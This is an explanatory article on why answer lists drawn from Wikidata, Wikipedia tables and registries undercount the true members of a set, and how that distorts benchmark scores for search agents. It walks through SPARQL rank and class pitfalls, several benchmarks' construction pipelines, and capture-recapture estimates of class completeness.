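# Answer sets taken from knowledge graphs, Wikipedia categories and official registries, and what they miss

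## Set questions, answer lists and what incompleteness means

A set question is one whose correct answer is every item that meets stated conditions, such as all the cathedrals in Mexico, all the sports at one Olympic Games, or all the trials begun in a given year for one type of vaccine. Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, now put such questions to agents, which are language models that search the web over many steps. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), for example, has 228 tasks in which an agent searches the Korean web and returns a whole set as one table. Benchmarks score each answer against a gold set, the list of items treated as the complete correct answer.

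Some benchmark makers compile the gold set by hand. Others take it from Wikidata, a free database of facts that volunteers edit; from Wikipedia's categories, which group articles on similar subjects; or from an official registry, such as a regulator's list of licensed banks. All of these sources have gaps and errors, which make the scores less accurate.

### One question and three lists

A cathedral is the church where a bishop has their seat, so the set of cathedrals changes when a Church redraws its dioceses, the territories that bishops govern. On 28 September 2019 the Catholic Church created three new dioceses from parts of the Archdiocese of Mexico, each with its own cathedral. One of these cathedrals, San Bernardino de Siena in Xochimilco, is a sixteenth-century building. The Catholic directory GCatholic lists 2019 as the year it became a cathedral, on the page *Catedral San Bernardino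 de Siena*.

Suppose a benchmark asks for the current Catholic cathedrals in Mexico, and its gold set comes from a list whose editors never added three new cathedrals and never removed a church that had lost its cathedral status. The gold set then differs from the true set, which consists of the items that meet the question's conditions, whether or not any source lists them. The agent's answer is a third list, which can differ from both.

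| Church | In the true set | In the gold set | In the agent's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Cathedral, Mexico City | Yes | Yes | Yes | The scorer credits a correct answer |
| Puebla Cathedral | Yes | Yes | No | The scorer counts a real omission |
| San Bernardino de Siena, Xochimilco | Yes | No | Yes | False error |
| Cathedral of the Diocese of Iztapalapa | Yes | No | No | Hidden omission |
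| A former cathedral | No | Yes | No | The scorer counts an omission where there is none |
| Basilica of Guadalupe, Mexico City | No | No | Yes | The scorer rejects a wrong answer |

A false error is a correct answer that the scorer marks wrong because the gold set is incomplete, outdated or based on another criterion. A hidden omission is a true member missing from both the agent's answer and the gold set, so the score does not reflect it. Both can have the same cause, such as a list that nobody updated after 2019, but a false error is easier to discover because the agent's answer contains a name that somebody can look up.

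### Precision, recall and F1

Benchmarks usually score a returned set with three numbers. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct. Recall is the share of correct items that the system returned. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, a benchmark of 900 research questions, write S for the submitted set and G for the gold set, and compute for each question:

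- precision P = |S ∩ G| / |S|
- recall R = |S ∩ G| / |G|
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They then average over all the questions.

Suppose a question has ten true members, the gold set lists all ten, and an agent returns eight items, six of them right. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, its recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and its F1 is 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two, which discourages guessing. An agent that returned a hundred items, including all ten members, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but the F1 is only 0.18.

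None of these formulas uses the true set. Measured precision counts an item as correct only if it is in the gold set, and measured recall divides by the size of the gold set. When the gold set is complete and correct, as in this example, the measured values equal the real ones. Otherwise, they show how well the agent's list agrees with the gold set.

### What an absent entry means

A scorer needs a rule for items that the gold set does not contain, and database researchers have long used two. A fact missing from a source is false under the closed-world assumption and unknown under the open-world assumption. Knowledge graphs, for example, are databases that store facts as subject, property and value, such as "Marie Curie, citizen of, Poland". If a graph holds only that fact about Curie's citizenship, the claim that she was also an Australian citizen is false under the first assumption and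 unknown under the second. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods for describing and measuring gaps in knowledge graphs.

The closed-world rule makes sense when someone controls what enters the set. The survey's examples include a company's database of its employees and the membership of major sports leagues. Large general-purpose graphs mostly follow the open-world rule, because nobody expects them to be complete. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) notes that RDF, the standard data format for such graphs, also follows the open-world rule.

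Neither the open-world nor the closed-world reading is satisfactory on its own. A strict open-world reading never allows the answer "no", so any set question that contains an exclusion returns an empty list. For example, a question about Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens would return nobody, because the graph might lack a record of any given winner's US citizenship. The closed-world reading returns a full list, but it treats a missing record as a "no" even where nobody has checked.

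A scorer that marks every unlisted answer wrong applies the closed-world assumption. If the gold set came from Wikidata, the scorer treats missing facts as false, though Wikidata was never meant to be read that way. *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (Yang, Lin and Zhang, 2022) gives an example from knowledge graph completion, a task in which a model predicts facts that a graph lacks. One test query was for the sports in the 1956 Summer Olympics, and the answer key listed only swimming and sailing. The model ranked each of them fifth, behind water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, so it scored 20% on mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by each correct answer's position. But all four higher-ranked sports were also part of the Games. When the researchers checked the model's first 30 predictions by hand and added the missing true answers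 to the key, the score for the same predictions rose to 82%.

That measure depends on ranking, while agent benchmarks mostly score unordered sets, but the same rule applies to both. Gupta and colleagues label an answer "correct with extraneous answers" when it contains the whole gold set plus other items, and they interpret this as hedging, or padding the list with guesses. An agent that found every member of the gold set and one true member missing from it would get the same label.

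### The source measured against an ideal one

Razniewski and colleagues define completeness and recall by comparing an actual knowledge graph K with an ideal one, Kⁱ, that contains every true statement about the subject area. A selection condition σ picks out the statements that fit a pattern, such as all statements that someone was born in Warsaw. K is complete for that condition if σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ), and its recall is |σ(K)| / |σ(Kⁱ)|. For a set question, σ(Kⁱ) yields the true set, and σ(K) yields the gold set that a benchmark maker would get from K.

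This recall is a property of the source, regardless of how well any agent performs, and it can be low. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) noted that DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, held 6 of the 35 winners of the Dijkstra Prize, an award in distributed computing, which is a recall of 17%. A gold set taken from DBpedia at that time would have caused the other 29 winners to be wrongly counted as errors.

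Nobody has the ideal graph, so the definitions are useful only where somebody knows something about it from another source. The survey describes two kinds of statement that can supply this knowledge. A completeness assertion states that the graph contains everything that meets a given condition, such as all the doctoral students Curie advised. A cardinality assertion gives only the true number of items. If Curie won 37 awards and the graph lists two, its recall for her awards is about 5%, even though the other 35 remain unidentified.

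Where no such statement exists, researchers often fall back on the partial completeness assumption that if a source lists at least one value of a property for a subject, it lists them all. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes this as a common heuristic for deciding which missing facts to count as false. Under this assumption, if a graph records one award for Curie, she won no others, but if it records no pets, she may still have had some. The assumption suits properties that can have only one value, such as a birthplace, but can easily fail for others. As Galárraga and colleagues point out, a graph that lists only one of Barack Obama's two children would be treated as complete.

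The partial assumption helps less than it seems to with most set questions, because of the direction in which a graph stores its facts. It covers questions such as "Which awards did Marie Curie win?", which start from one subject and ask for the values of one property. "Which cathedrals are in Mexico?" starts from a value and asks for the subjects that have it. The graph typically records the country as a property of each cathedral, so the assumption implies only that a cathedral with a recorded country has no second one. It implies nothing about a cathedral whose entry lacks a country, or one that has no entry. One could reverse the property and treat the cathedrals as values that belong to Mexico, but then a single listed cathedral would be enough to declare the list complete. Since practically every gold set has at least one member, the partial assumption would then amount to the closed-world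 assumption. Galárraga and colleagues see little sense in asking whether a graph holds all the citizens of France, and ask instead whether it holds all the nationalities of one person.

*Start from Zero* (2024), which also deals with knowledge graph completion, offers another compromise. It uses the similarity between properties to choose a group of predictions to count as false, so the scorer doesn't have to reject every unlisted prediction.

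### Missing members, outdated entries and inconsistent criteria

Razniewski and colleagues attribute missing members to gaps in the documents that editors and programs use, documents that neither can access, errors in automatic extraction, and the limited time of the people involved. These causes have little to do with whether an item meets the question's conditions.

An outdated entry is one that was once correct. The survey's formal framework leaves out this kind of error because it assumes, for simplicity, that everything in the source is true. Benchmark makers can't ignore it. If a church has lost its rank but stays on the list, the benchmark penalises an agent that rightly leaves it out and rewards one that copied an old page. Lists can also become incomplete over time. A list of Mexican cathedrals that was complete in August 2019 lacked three by October. Gupta and colleagues try to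 limit the problem by tying their questions to a date or a fixed source, such as the 2020 census. They still expect to review the answers periodically, because websites disappear and their contents change.

Membership criteria are harder to deal with, because there is no true set to compare with until someone chooses them. GCatholic's table *Cathedrals in the World* gives Mexico 98 cathedrals, 6 co-cathedrals (churches that share the function with another) and 11 former cathedrals. The Catholic total is therefore 98, 104 with co-cathedrals, or 115 with former cathedrals as well. The question "cathedrals in Mexico" also covers other denominations, such as the Antiochian Orthodox, who have a cathedral in Mexico City. Razniewski and colleagues also use cathedrals as an example of this difficulty, asking how to count those that were destroyed or rebuilt, and they restrict their methods to sharply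 defined classes, such as the member states of the United Nations. Even the corrected Olympic answers depend on a choice of criteria, because they count dressage and show jumping as two sports, whereas the Olympic programme treats both as equestrian events.

A list can be defended under any one of these criteria, but problems arise when its editors mix several. Mexico City, for example, has a Maronite and a Melkite cathedral, which belong to two Eastern churches in communion with Rome. No reasonable question would fit a list that included the Maronite cathedral but left out the Melkite one.

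### Why benchmark makers use these sources

Knowledge graphs are attractive sources because they can supply many answers with little work. *WikiChurches* (2021), a dataset of church photographs for training image-recognition systems, drew 10,625 European churches from Wikidata with one query in SPARQL, the query language for such graphs. The query required an architectural style, a country and at least one image, so it excluded any church without a recorded style. *DRBENCHER* (2026), which tests whether agents can identify an entity, look up its properties and calculate with them, needs only a Wikidata type identifier or a short starting list to cover a new topic. Its 354 questions span five fields, from biochemistry to security.

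Making a gold set by hand takes far more work than taking one from a structured list. For their 900 questions, Gupta and colleagues had three reviewers research the answers independently, without seeing the original key. They then compared the results and settled the disagreements. Structured lists also simplify scoring. The *Ko-WideSearch* scoring program matches an agent's rows to the gold table on key columns and grades every cell by fixed rules, without using a language model as a judge.

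Gaps do little harm in some of these uses. A collection of church photographs needs many examples, and ten thousand will do even if several thousand more exist. A question about one entity's properties can be answered even if the graph lacks other entities of the same type. Gaps matter more for a set question, because it tests the agent's implicit claim that there is nothing more to find. Gupta and colleagues regard the decision to stop searching as perhaps the most critical skill in their benchmark, since the agent has to tell "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist." The scorer can check that decision only against the gold set.

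The gaps are also unlikely to be random. Gupta and colleagues found that agents tend to miss the obscure members of a set. Knowledge graphs seem to have a similar weakness. In the experiments that Razniewski and colleagues review, a subject's popularity reliably indicated that its entry was complete. If both tendencies hold for a given class, the gold set will often lack the same items that an agent overlooks, and more omissions will go undetected than if the gaps in the two lists were independent. An agent that found only the well-known members could then reach a measured recall of 100%.

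## How a Wikidata query becomes an answer list

A gold set taken from Wikidata is the result of a SPARQL query. The query returns an item only if Wikidata holds every statement the query requires, so each condition can leave out true members or let in false ones. Most benchmark makers then check the items on the list, but these checks can only remove false members, not add missing ones.

### Items, statements, qualifiers and ranks

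Each thing in Wikidata has an item, whose identifier starts with Q. Mexico is Q96, and the class of cathedrals is Q2977. Properties have identifiers that start with P, such as P17 for "country". A statement joins an item, a property and a value, as in "Puebla Cathedral, country, Mexico". Editors can add references, which give a statement's source, and qualifiers, which date it or narrow its scope.

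Qualifiers are necessary because one property can have several values. In *Statements with Qualifiers*, part of a tutorial on the Wikidata Query Service, a query for the release dates of the nine Star Wars films returns 32 results, because each film has different dates for different countries. A qualifier on each date names the country.

Every statement also has one of three ranks, defined in Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*. "Normal" is the default and implies no judgement. "Preferred" marks the most current value or the one that best represents consensus. "Deprecated" marks errors, including beliefs that were once held but never true, such as the Earth being the centre of the cosmos. Editors should not deprecate a value that used to be correct, but should keep it and add start and end dates as qualifiers.

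### One query, line by line

This query lists the cathedrals in Mexico:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?church WHERE {
  ?church wdt:P31/wdt:P279* wd:Q2977 .
  ?church wdt:P17 wd:Q96 .
}
```

The first line names a variable, `?church`, which stands for any item that meets the conditions below it. `DISTINCT` removes duplicates. Without it, a church with two class statements that both lead to "cathedral" would appear twice.

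The second line sets the class. P31 is the property "instance of", which links an individual thing to its class, and P279 is "subclass of", which links a class to a broader one. The slash means "followed by", and the asterisk means "zero or more times". A church therefore qualifies if it is an instance of "cathedral" or of any direct or indirect subclass, such as "Catholic cathedral".

The third line requires the value "Mexico" for the property "country". An item must satisfy both lines to appear in the result.

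The prefix `wdt:` is shorthand that links an item directly to a value, ignoring qualifiers and references. It also leaves out some values because of their rank.

### Missing classes and uneven hierarchies

A query for cathedrals misses any whose item has no "instance of" statement, or has only a broader class such as "church building", because the query follows "subclass of" links from narrow classes to broad ones. It also wrongly returns a large church that people loosely call a cathedral if an editor has entered "cathedral" as its class.

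Mistakes of this kind affect one church at a time, but a mistake in the class hierarchy affects a whole group. Suppose editors have filed Mexico's six co-cathedrals under a separate class. The gold set then includes all six or none, depending on whether someone has stated that "co-cathedral" is a subclass of "cathedral". Anyone can add or delete that statement without editing any church's entry, so a benchmark maker who checks only those entries would not see the cause.

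Some queries avoid this risk by leaving out the chain, but they miss members that editors filed only under a narrower class. An example query from the University of Freiburg finds German cities by requiring each item to be a direct instance of "city", so it would miss a city filed only under "big city".

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikidata's servers, faced the same problem when it had to separate scholarly publications from everything else. Even the Foundation used a fixed list of classes instead of relying on the "subclass of" chain. According to *The Wikidata Query Service Split and its Impact on the Scholarly Graph* (Lubiana, Rasberry and Mietchen, 2025), its search team chose 49 classes from a list of more than 4,000. The 49 are "scholarly article" and 24 of its subclasses, "thesis" and 15 of its subclasses, and eight others. One of the eight is "Bachelor of Literature", which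 is a degree and not a type of document, though a single example doesn't show how common such errors are.

### Missing countries and combined conditions

The country condition loses members in a simpler way. The query matches only churches whose entries state the country, so it misses a church whose entry gives only the city of Puebla, even though a reader could infer that the church is in Mexico. A benchmark maker can write a longer query that follows links from the city to the state and from the state to the country, but this adds another chain of links that may be broken.

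Losses accumulate when a query has several conditions. If 95% of Mexican cathedrals had a usable class and 90% had a country, and the gaps were independent, the query would return about 86% of them. If every cathedral without a usable class also lacked a country, it would return 90%. Each further condition, such as a building date or an architect, can lower the share but not raise it.

Exclusions have the opposite effect. A query for cathedrals in Mexico that are not Catholic would remove those with a recorded Catholic denomination, so a Catholic cathedral with no recorded denomination would wrongly stay on the list.

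### Values hidden by rank

The short form `wdt:` returns an item's preferred-rank values for a property, or its normal-rank values if none are preferred. It never returns deprecated values. What a set query returns therefore depends on how editors ranked the values, and following Wikidata's guidance gives different results for similar facts. The guidance recommends preferred rank for a city's current mayor and normal rank for earlier mayors, but normal rank for all of Hillary Clinton's past positions, including US senator. A short-form query for everyone who has been mayor of that city returns only the current mayor, while a query for everyone who has been a senator can still find Clinton. If the question is about current senators, the same query wrongly includes Clinton.

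In an example from course slides at UMBC, a university in Maryland, a short-form query for Donald Trump's spouses returns only his current wife.

The "instance of" property can lose values in the same way. The table shows whether the query returns each of five invented churches in Mexico, all of which have a country value. The long form reads every statement and its rank, and here it excludes deprecated statements.

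| Values of "instance of" | A cathedral now? | Short form | Long form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cathedral (normal) | Yes | Returned | Returned |
| Cathedral (normal), basilica (preferred) | Yes | Missing | Returned |
| Cathedral until 2010 (normal), parish church (normal) | No | Returned | Returned |
| Cathedral until 2010 (normal), parish church (preferred) | No | Missing | Returned |
| Cathedral, entered by mistake (deprecated) | No | Missing | Missing |

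In the long form, the class condition becomes three lines:

```
?church p:P31 ?statement .
?statement ps:P31/wdt:P279* wd:Q2977 .
MINUS { ?statement wikibase:rank wikibase:DeprecatedRank }
```

The prefix `p:` leads from the item to the statement, and `ps:` leads from the statement to its value. This version recovers the church in the second row but also returns the former cathedral in the fourth. To exclude former cathedrals, the query needs another condition on the end date, which works only where editors have entered one. The "subclass of" steps in this query still use the short form, so ranks can also hide links in the class hierarchy.

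A benchmark maker who works from a downloaded copy may not have this choice. *RDF binding*, Wikimedia's export documentation, describes a "full" export, which contains every statement, and a "truthy" export, which leaves out deprecated statements and also normal ones where a preferred one exists. No query on a truthy copy can recover the church in the second row.

Editors also apply ranks inconsistently. On Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers and editors report problems, one editor complains that most new users don't notice ranks, and that they add statements with the wrong rank or delete statements they should have marked as deprecated. This is one person's experience and doesn't show how often it happens, but it suggests that the same query can give different results for two similar items only because of how editors handled their statements.

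### Things that have no item

A query can't return a church that has no item. Wikidata's notability policy allows an item for anything that has a page on Wikipedia or a sister project, anything that serious public sources describe, and anything that other items need for their statements. A cathedral easily qualifies, but the policy is more restrictive for classes with many obscure members, such as local sports clubs or small companies, some of which may have no serious source.

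Limited technical capacity has also kept items out. Bluerasberry (2026), in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, writes that since 2015 Wikidata has turned away large uploads and institutional partners because its query software could not handle the load. Bluerasberry is the username of Lane Rasberry, who co-wrote the paper on the split and declares a professional interest in Wikidata's growth. The article doesn't estimate how many items are missing as a result. If the account is right, whole collections can be absent even if every item in them would meet the notability policy.

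### The split of the query service

The same shortage of capacity changed what a query can reach. Until 2025, one public query service covered all of Wikidata, which had grown to more than 16 billion facts and was gaining about a billion a year. Rebuilding the database from a copy took one to two months, and queries timed out more and more often. On 9 May 2025, the operators split it into a main graph and a scholarly graph, according to Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split*. By August the main graph held about 77 million items and the scholarly graph about 45 million, as Lubiana and colleagues report. An older service that covered both stayed available until engineers switched it off on 20 January 2026, according to a log on Wikimedia Phabricator.

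The split deleted nothing from Wikidata, and a query for cathedrals works as before. But a query for theses on cathedral architecture, or for people who wrote papers about vaccines, may need facts from both graphs. If someone runs the pre-split version on the main service, it can return an empty or shorter list without an error message. The corrected version has to fetch some of its data from the other service, which Bluerasberry considers too difficult in practice.

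The pattern for classes is especially fragile. Publications moved to the scholarly graph, but the items for their classes stayed in the main one. An example query by Lubiana and colleagues has to take an article's type from the scholarly graph and that type's name from the main graph. A query run only on the scholarly service therefore finds no "subclass of" statements for those classes, so a query for theses returns only items filed directly under "thesis" and misses those filed under its subclasses.

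Benchmark makers who store their queries to rerun later may have to rewrite them, because the current service uses its own variant of SPARQL and the Wikimedia Foundation plans to replace the query software by summer 2027. The candidates are QLever and Virtuoso. The volunteers behind Scholia, a website that displays research profiles from Wikidata, have already adapted about 400 queries. Other organisations also run services that cover the undivided graph, including one that the University of Freiburg hosts for Scholia. A benchmark maker therefore needs to record which service answered a query, and when, so that others can reproduce the gold set.

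### QAMPARI and the filter for text evidence

Several benchmarks add steps between the query and the gold set. The best documented steps are in *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of questions with at least five answers each. It has 2,000 questions for development and testing and about 62,000 for training.

The researchers first chose 135 relations that are common in Wikidata and have many members, such as "received award". Some relations were too vague to make a sensible question. For example, "What is located in Paris?" could refer to buildings, parks or companies. For these relations, the researchers used Wikidata's class hierarchy to limit the answers to one type, as in "Which cultural organization is located in Paris?" Like the query for cathedrals, such a question depends on the "subclass of" chain.

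They then combined each relation with every possible entity and kept the 1,431,268 queries that had at least five answers. Since the benchmark was meant to test systems that read Wikipedia, each answer also needed support in Wikipedia's text. For the claim that Steven Spielberg was a screenwriter of *The Goonies*, a program searched the film's page for sentences that mention Spielberg, and Spielberg's page for sentences that mention the film. They then used an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another, to check whether each sentence, together with the two before it, implied "The Goonies has Steven Spielberg as screenwriter". If at least one sentence did, the answer counted as validated.

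A query was kept if at least 80% of its answers were validated and it had between 5 and 200 validated answers. Only 60,792 queries, about 4%, met both conditions. Each query's gold set contains only its validated answers.

The filter can therefore shorten a correct list. Suppose Wikidata lists 20 winners of a prize, all of them genuine, and the program finds evidence for 16. The query passes with exactly 80%, and the gold set has 16 names. A system that returned all 20 would have a measured precision of 0.80, because the other four winners would be counted as errors even though they are correct and listed in Wikidata.

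Amouyal and colleagues checked a sample of the filter's decisions by hand. The filter removed 70% of the sentences that mentioned both entities without supporting the claim, but also 7.5% of those that did support it. The loss of true answers could be smaller than 7.5%, because an answer with several supporting sentences needs only one to pass. It could also be larger, because some true answers have no candidate sentence. For example, a page may use a name that Wikidata doesn't list, or give the fact only in a table.

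Questions with two conditions pass through the filter twice. For "What movies were produced and directed by Clint Eastwood?", a film needs validated evidence that he produced it and that he directed it. If each check independently lost 7.5% of the true answers, the final list would miss about 14% of them.

Finally, 24 crowd workers examined 30,259 answers. Each worker saw a question, an answer and the relevant Wikipedia pages, and judged whether the text supported the answer. The researchers inserted wrong answers in 10% of cases to identify careless workers, and rechecked by hand every answer a worker marked incorrect. The workers confirmed 96.6% of the answers. If a question fell below five answers, the researchers replaced it.

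That figure is good evidence that the listed answers are true, but it doesn't measure how many are missing, because no worker was asked to look for more. The 80% rule has the same limit, since it divides by the number of answers in Wikidata, not the true number. Even DBpedia's list, which has only 6 of the 35 Dijkstra Prize winners, would pass with 100% if Wikipedia's text supported all six. Amouyal and colleagues call the incomplete gold sets a key limitation, and one of them searched for additional answers to 200 test questions.

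### Answers from "List of X" tables

Part of QAMPARI comes from 1,897 Wikipedia tables rather than from Wikidata. Each table has a title of the form "List of X" and at least five rows, and a program identified the column that names the members. A list of satirical magazines produces the question "What magazine is a satirical magazine?" Fixing the value of another column produces narrower questions, such as which museums are in Concord, Massachusetts. The tables yielded 170 simple questions and 6,036 narrower ones. In the development and test sets, the simple table questions have 24 answers on average, compared with 16 for simple Wikidata questions.

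Tables avoid the problems with classes and ranks, because an editor has already decided what belongs. But the gold set follows that editor's criteria, which the question doesn't state. The evidence check is also cruder than for Wikidata, because it requires each member's own Wikipedia page to contain the relevant words from the table's title. A magazine without a page fails, and so might one whose page describes it in other words, such as "humour weekly". The 80% rule applies here too, so a question's answer list can be missing a fifth of the table's rows.

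### RoMQA and facts matched to sentences

In *RoMQA*, Zhong, Shi and colleagues (2022) applied the text requirement earlier, using only Wikidata facts that an existing dataset had matched to sentences. From these facts they built groups of related conditions, such as being a pianist, being born in Paris and playing Western classical music. A program then combined up to four conditions into a query and turned some of them into exclusions. The researchers discarded any query with 5,000 or more answers. The remaining answer lists are longer than QAMPARI's, with a mean of 108.6 answers and a median of 11.

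Crowd workers wrote a question for each query, and two others checked whether it matched. The researchers kept a question only if both agreed, which excluded 11%. This makes it likely that the question and the query have the same meaning, but nobody checked whether the query returns everyone who fits.

Exclusions are the riskiest part of this design. One question is "Who was a Western classical music pianist, not born in Paris?" The gold set is the list of classical pianists minus those with Paris as their recorded birthplace. A pianist born in Paris whose birthplace is missing from the data stays in the gold set, so a system that correctly leaves this person out loses recall.

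A missing property does more harm in one of RoMQA's two test formats, where the system receives 100 candidates and has to pick the correct ones. To make the task difficult, the wrong candidates can include people who meet only some of the conditions. For the question about Parisian pianists who play classical music, a pianist born in Paris with no recorded genre would be one of these. If that pianist does play classical music, the benchmark treats a correct answer as wrong, and the most capable systems are the most likely to select that pianist.

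### KGQAGen and agreement with the graph

More recent benchmarks use language models to write the questions and run queries to check them. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) audits 16 older datasets and introduces a method of this kind, KGQAGen. KGQAGen starts from an item on Wikipedia's list of vital articles and collects about 15 of its neighbours in Wikidata. A language model checks whether these facts are enough for an interesting question. If not, it lists the items to explore next, and the program adds a random sample of their neighbours. Once the model rates the facts as sufficient, it writes a question, a set of answers and a SPARQL query.

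The program then runs the query on Wikidata. If the result equals the model's answers, the program accepts the question. If not, a smaller language model rewrites the query and the program tries again, up to three times. It drops questions that still fail. Of 15,451 questions, 10,787 passed. The researchers checked 300 of these by hand and found 289 (96%) correct.

The loop revises the query but never the answers, so a set question can end up with an incomplete answer list. The model writes its answers from a sample of the facts. If a composer has five operas in Wikidata and the sample contained two, the model may propose two, and the query will return five. The rewriting step then has to find a query that returns only those two. If it succeeds, perhaps by adding a condition that the question doesn't mention, the benchmark's gold set omits three answers that Wikidata contained. If it fails,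 the question is dropped. Both outcomes favour short lists, which may be one reason 84.5% of the accepted questions have a single answer.

Even when the loop works as intended, both of the lists it compares come from Wikidata. In the notation of Razniewski and colleagues, the loop tests whether the model's answers equal σ(K), the result from the actual graph, but it can't test whether σ(K) equals σ(Kⁱ), the result from an ideal one. If the graph lacks a composer's sixth opera, the model is never given it and no query returns it, so the two lists match even though both are incomplete. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in Wikidata limit the quality of the questions.

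The manual check is stronger evidence, because people can consult other sources and the researchers' protocol counts an incomplete answer as an error. But it includes few questions with several answers. In the whole dataset, 9.7% of the questions have three or more answers, so a sample of 300 would have about 29. Anywhere from none to all of the 11 errors could be among them, so accuracy on them could be anywhere from about 62% to 100%.

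### DRBENCHER and the assumption of uniqueness

Each question in *DRBENCHER* ends in a calculation, so its answer is not a set. A question might give several clues to a mountain's identity and ask for the air pressure at its summit. For geographical topics, a SPARQL query selects entities that have the numbers needed for the calculation and pages on at least 20 Wikimedia sites, mostly Wikipedias in different languages. Questions in the other four fields start from identifiers in specialised databases, such as those for company filings or software vulnerabilities. A program computes the answer, so the arithmetic is reliable, but the stored values it uses may be wrong.

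Human reviewers accepted 268 of the 354 questions, or 76%. Of the 86 they rejected, 30 had outdated or incorrect data, 22 of them financial questions. Another 24 had descriptions that were ambiguous or fitted more than one entity. The questions were hard to judge. Two annotators agreed on 76% of a pooled set of 159, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.30. One of the researchers made the final decisions.

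The 24 ambiguous cases are relevant to set questions because a clue such as "the mountain that lies in this range and was first climbed in that year" implies that exactly one mountain fits, which is itself a claim of completeness. The researchers suggest that future versions could query Wikidata to confirm that each description is unique, but such a query would find a second match only if Wikidata held all the relevant facts about it.

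Language models introduced nineteen further errors, some of which changed the membership criterion but not the data. Wikidata's "found in taxon" property records that scientists detected a compound in an organism. In several biochemistry questions, the model reworded this as "produced by", which is a narrower claim because an organism can contain a compound it didn't make. In a set question, the same error would make some items in the gold set wrong answers, even though every item would still match Wikidata.

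## How much of a class Wikidata holds, and how that is estimated

A query shows how many cathedrals Wikidata lists, but not how many are missing. For some classes, an authority publishes the true number, which is simple to compare with Wikidata's count. For other classes, researchers have to estimate the total, using methods that ecologists developed to estimate the size of animal populations when they can't catch every animal.

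### Two lists and their overlap

Razniewski and colleagues explain the basic method with the example of a pond. A biologist catches seven fish, marks them and puts them back. In the next day's catch, 40% of the fish have a mark. If marked fish are as common in the pond as in the catch, the seven make up about 40% of all the fish. This gives an estimate of about 17 fish, while the pond in the example has 18.

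Ecologists call this capture-recapture, and it works in the same way for two lists of the same set. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ members and share m of them, the estimated size of the whole set is:

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

Suppose two researchers separately list a country's cathedrals. One finds 40, the other finds 42, and 36 are on both lists. The first researcher found 36 of the second's 42, or 86%. If the first also found 86% of all the cathedrals, there are about 47 in total (40 / 0.86). The two lists together name 46, so about one is missing.

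The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a cathedral on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists compiled from the web rarely meet this condition. Suppose the country has 60 cathedrals and 14 of them have no web page. Two researchers who search the web miss the same 14, so the three numbers don't change and the estimate is still 47. Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If one researcher concentrates on the north and the other on the south, two lists of 25 might share only five names. The formula then gives 125, even if the country has only 50 cathedrals.

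Mistakes in the lists also change the estimate. If three of the 42 were former cathedrals, which the first researcher rightly left out, the correct estimate would be 40 × 39 / 36, or 43. If two shared cathedrals went unmatched because the researchers spelled them differently, the estimate would rise to 49.

To measure gaps in Wikidata this way, a benchmark maker needs a second list from elsewhere, such as one made by a fresh manual search. Razniewski and colleagues warn that the method works only with samples from the real world, not from the graph itself. Two random samples of Wikidata's cathedrals would give a good estimate only of how many cathedrals are in Wikidata. Wikipedia is also a poor second list, because Wikidata's editors have copied so much from it.

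### Edits as repeated sightings

*Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs* (Luggen, Difallah and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that needs no second list. It treats Wikidata's edit history as a series of samples. Whenever someone adds, changes or deletes a statement that links two items, the method counts one mention of each item. In an example from an article about the method on the Swiss website SocietyByte, an edit involving the Eiffel Tower and Paris gives one mention of the class "monument" and one of the class "city".

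The researchers divided the edit history into 30-day periods and counted each item at most once per period, which gave them 370 million observations over six years. Few members of a class are likely to remain unseen if edits have mentioned almost every known member in many periods, but if many members have appeared in only one period, others have probably not appeared at all.

The two simplest estimates use four numbers:

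- D, the number of different members seen so far
- k, the number of periods
- f₁, the number of members seen in exactly one period
- n, the total number of observations, which counts a member once for every period in which it appears

The first-order jackknife estimates the class size as N ≈ D + ((k − 1)/k) · f₁. It leaves out one period at a time, checks how many members the list would lose, and averages the results. With many periods, it effectively assumes there are as many unseen members as members seen once.

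The Good-Turing estimate of a class's size is N ≈ D / (1 − f₁/n), where D is the number of distinct members observed, n is the number of observations, and f₁ is the number of members observed exactly once. The ratio f₁/n estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new member. The estimate equals D if every observed member has appeared at least twice, and is infinite if each has appeared only once. The formula treats all members as equally likely to appear.

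Suppose edits over 40 periods produced 400 observations of 60 cathedrals, 12 of which appeared in only one period. The jackknife estimates the total number of cathedrals as 60 + (39/40) × 12, or about 72. Good-Turing estimates it as 60 / (1 − 12/400), or about 62. A benchmark maker could therefore conclude from the same edit history that Wikidata lacks about 12 cathedrals or about 2, depending on the estimator.

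Luggen and colleagues also tested two variants of Good-Turing. One, which they call SOR, caps f₁ so that a burst of new items can't inflate the estimate. The other, Chao92, corrects for some members being more likely to appear than others, but it can greatly overestimate the class's size when many members have appeared only once.

All four methods assume that the class has a fixed size, sightings are independent, and each member's chance of appearing stays the same over time. Programs that upload or revise hundreds of items at once break these assumptions. A bulk upload adds many members that have appeared once, which raises the estimate. If another program later edits all of them, f₁ drops and the class looks complete, although nobody has looked for more members.

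The comparison with fish is also limited, because an uncaught fish can turn up in the next catch, but a cathedral without a Wikidata item can't appear in an edit until somebody creates the item. Edits to a church without a "cathedral" class don't count as sightings of a cathedral either. Luggen and colleagues treat such a church as missing, which they consider desirable because a query for the class wouldn't return it.

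### Eight classes with outside counts

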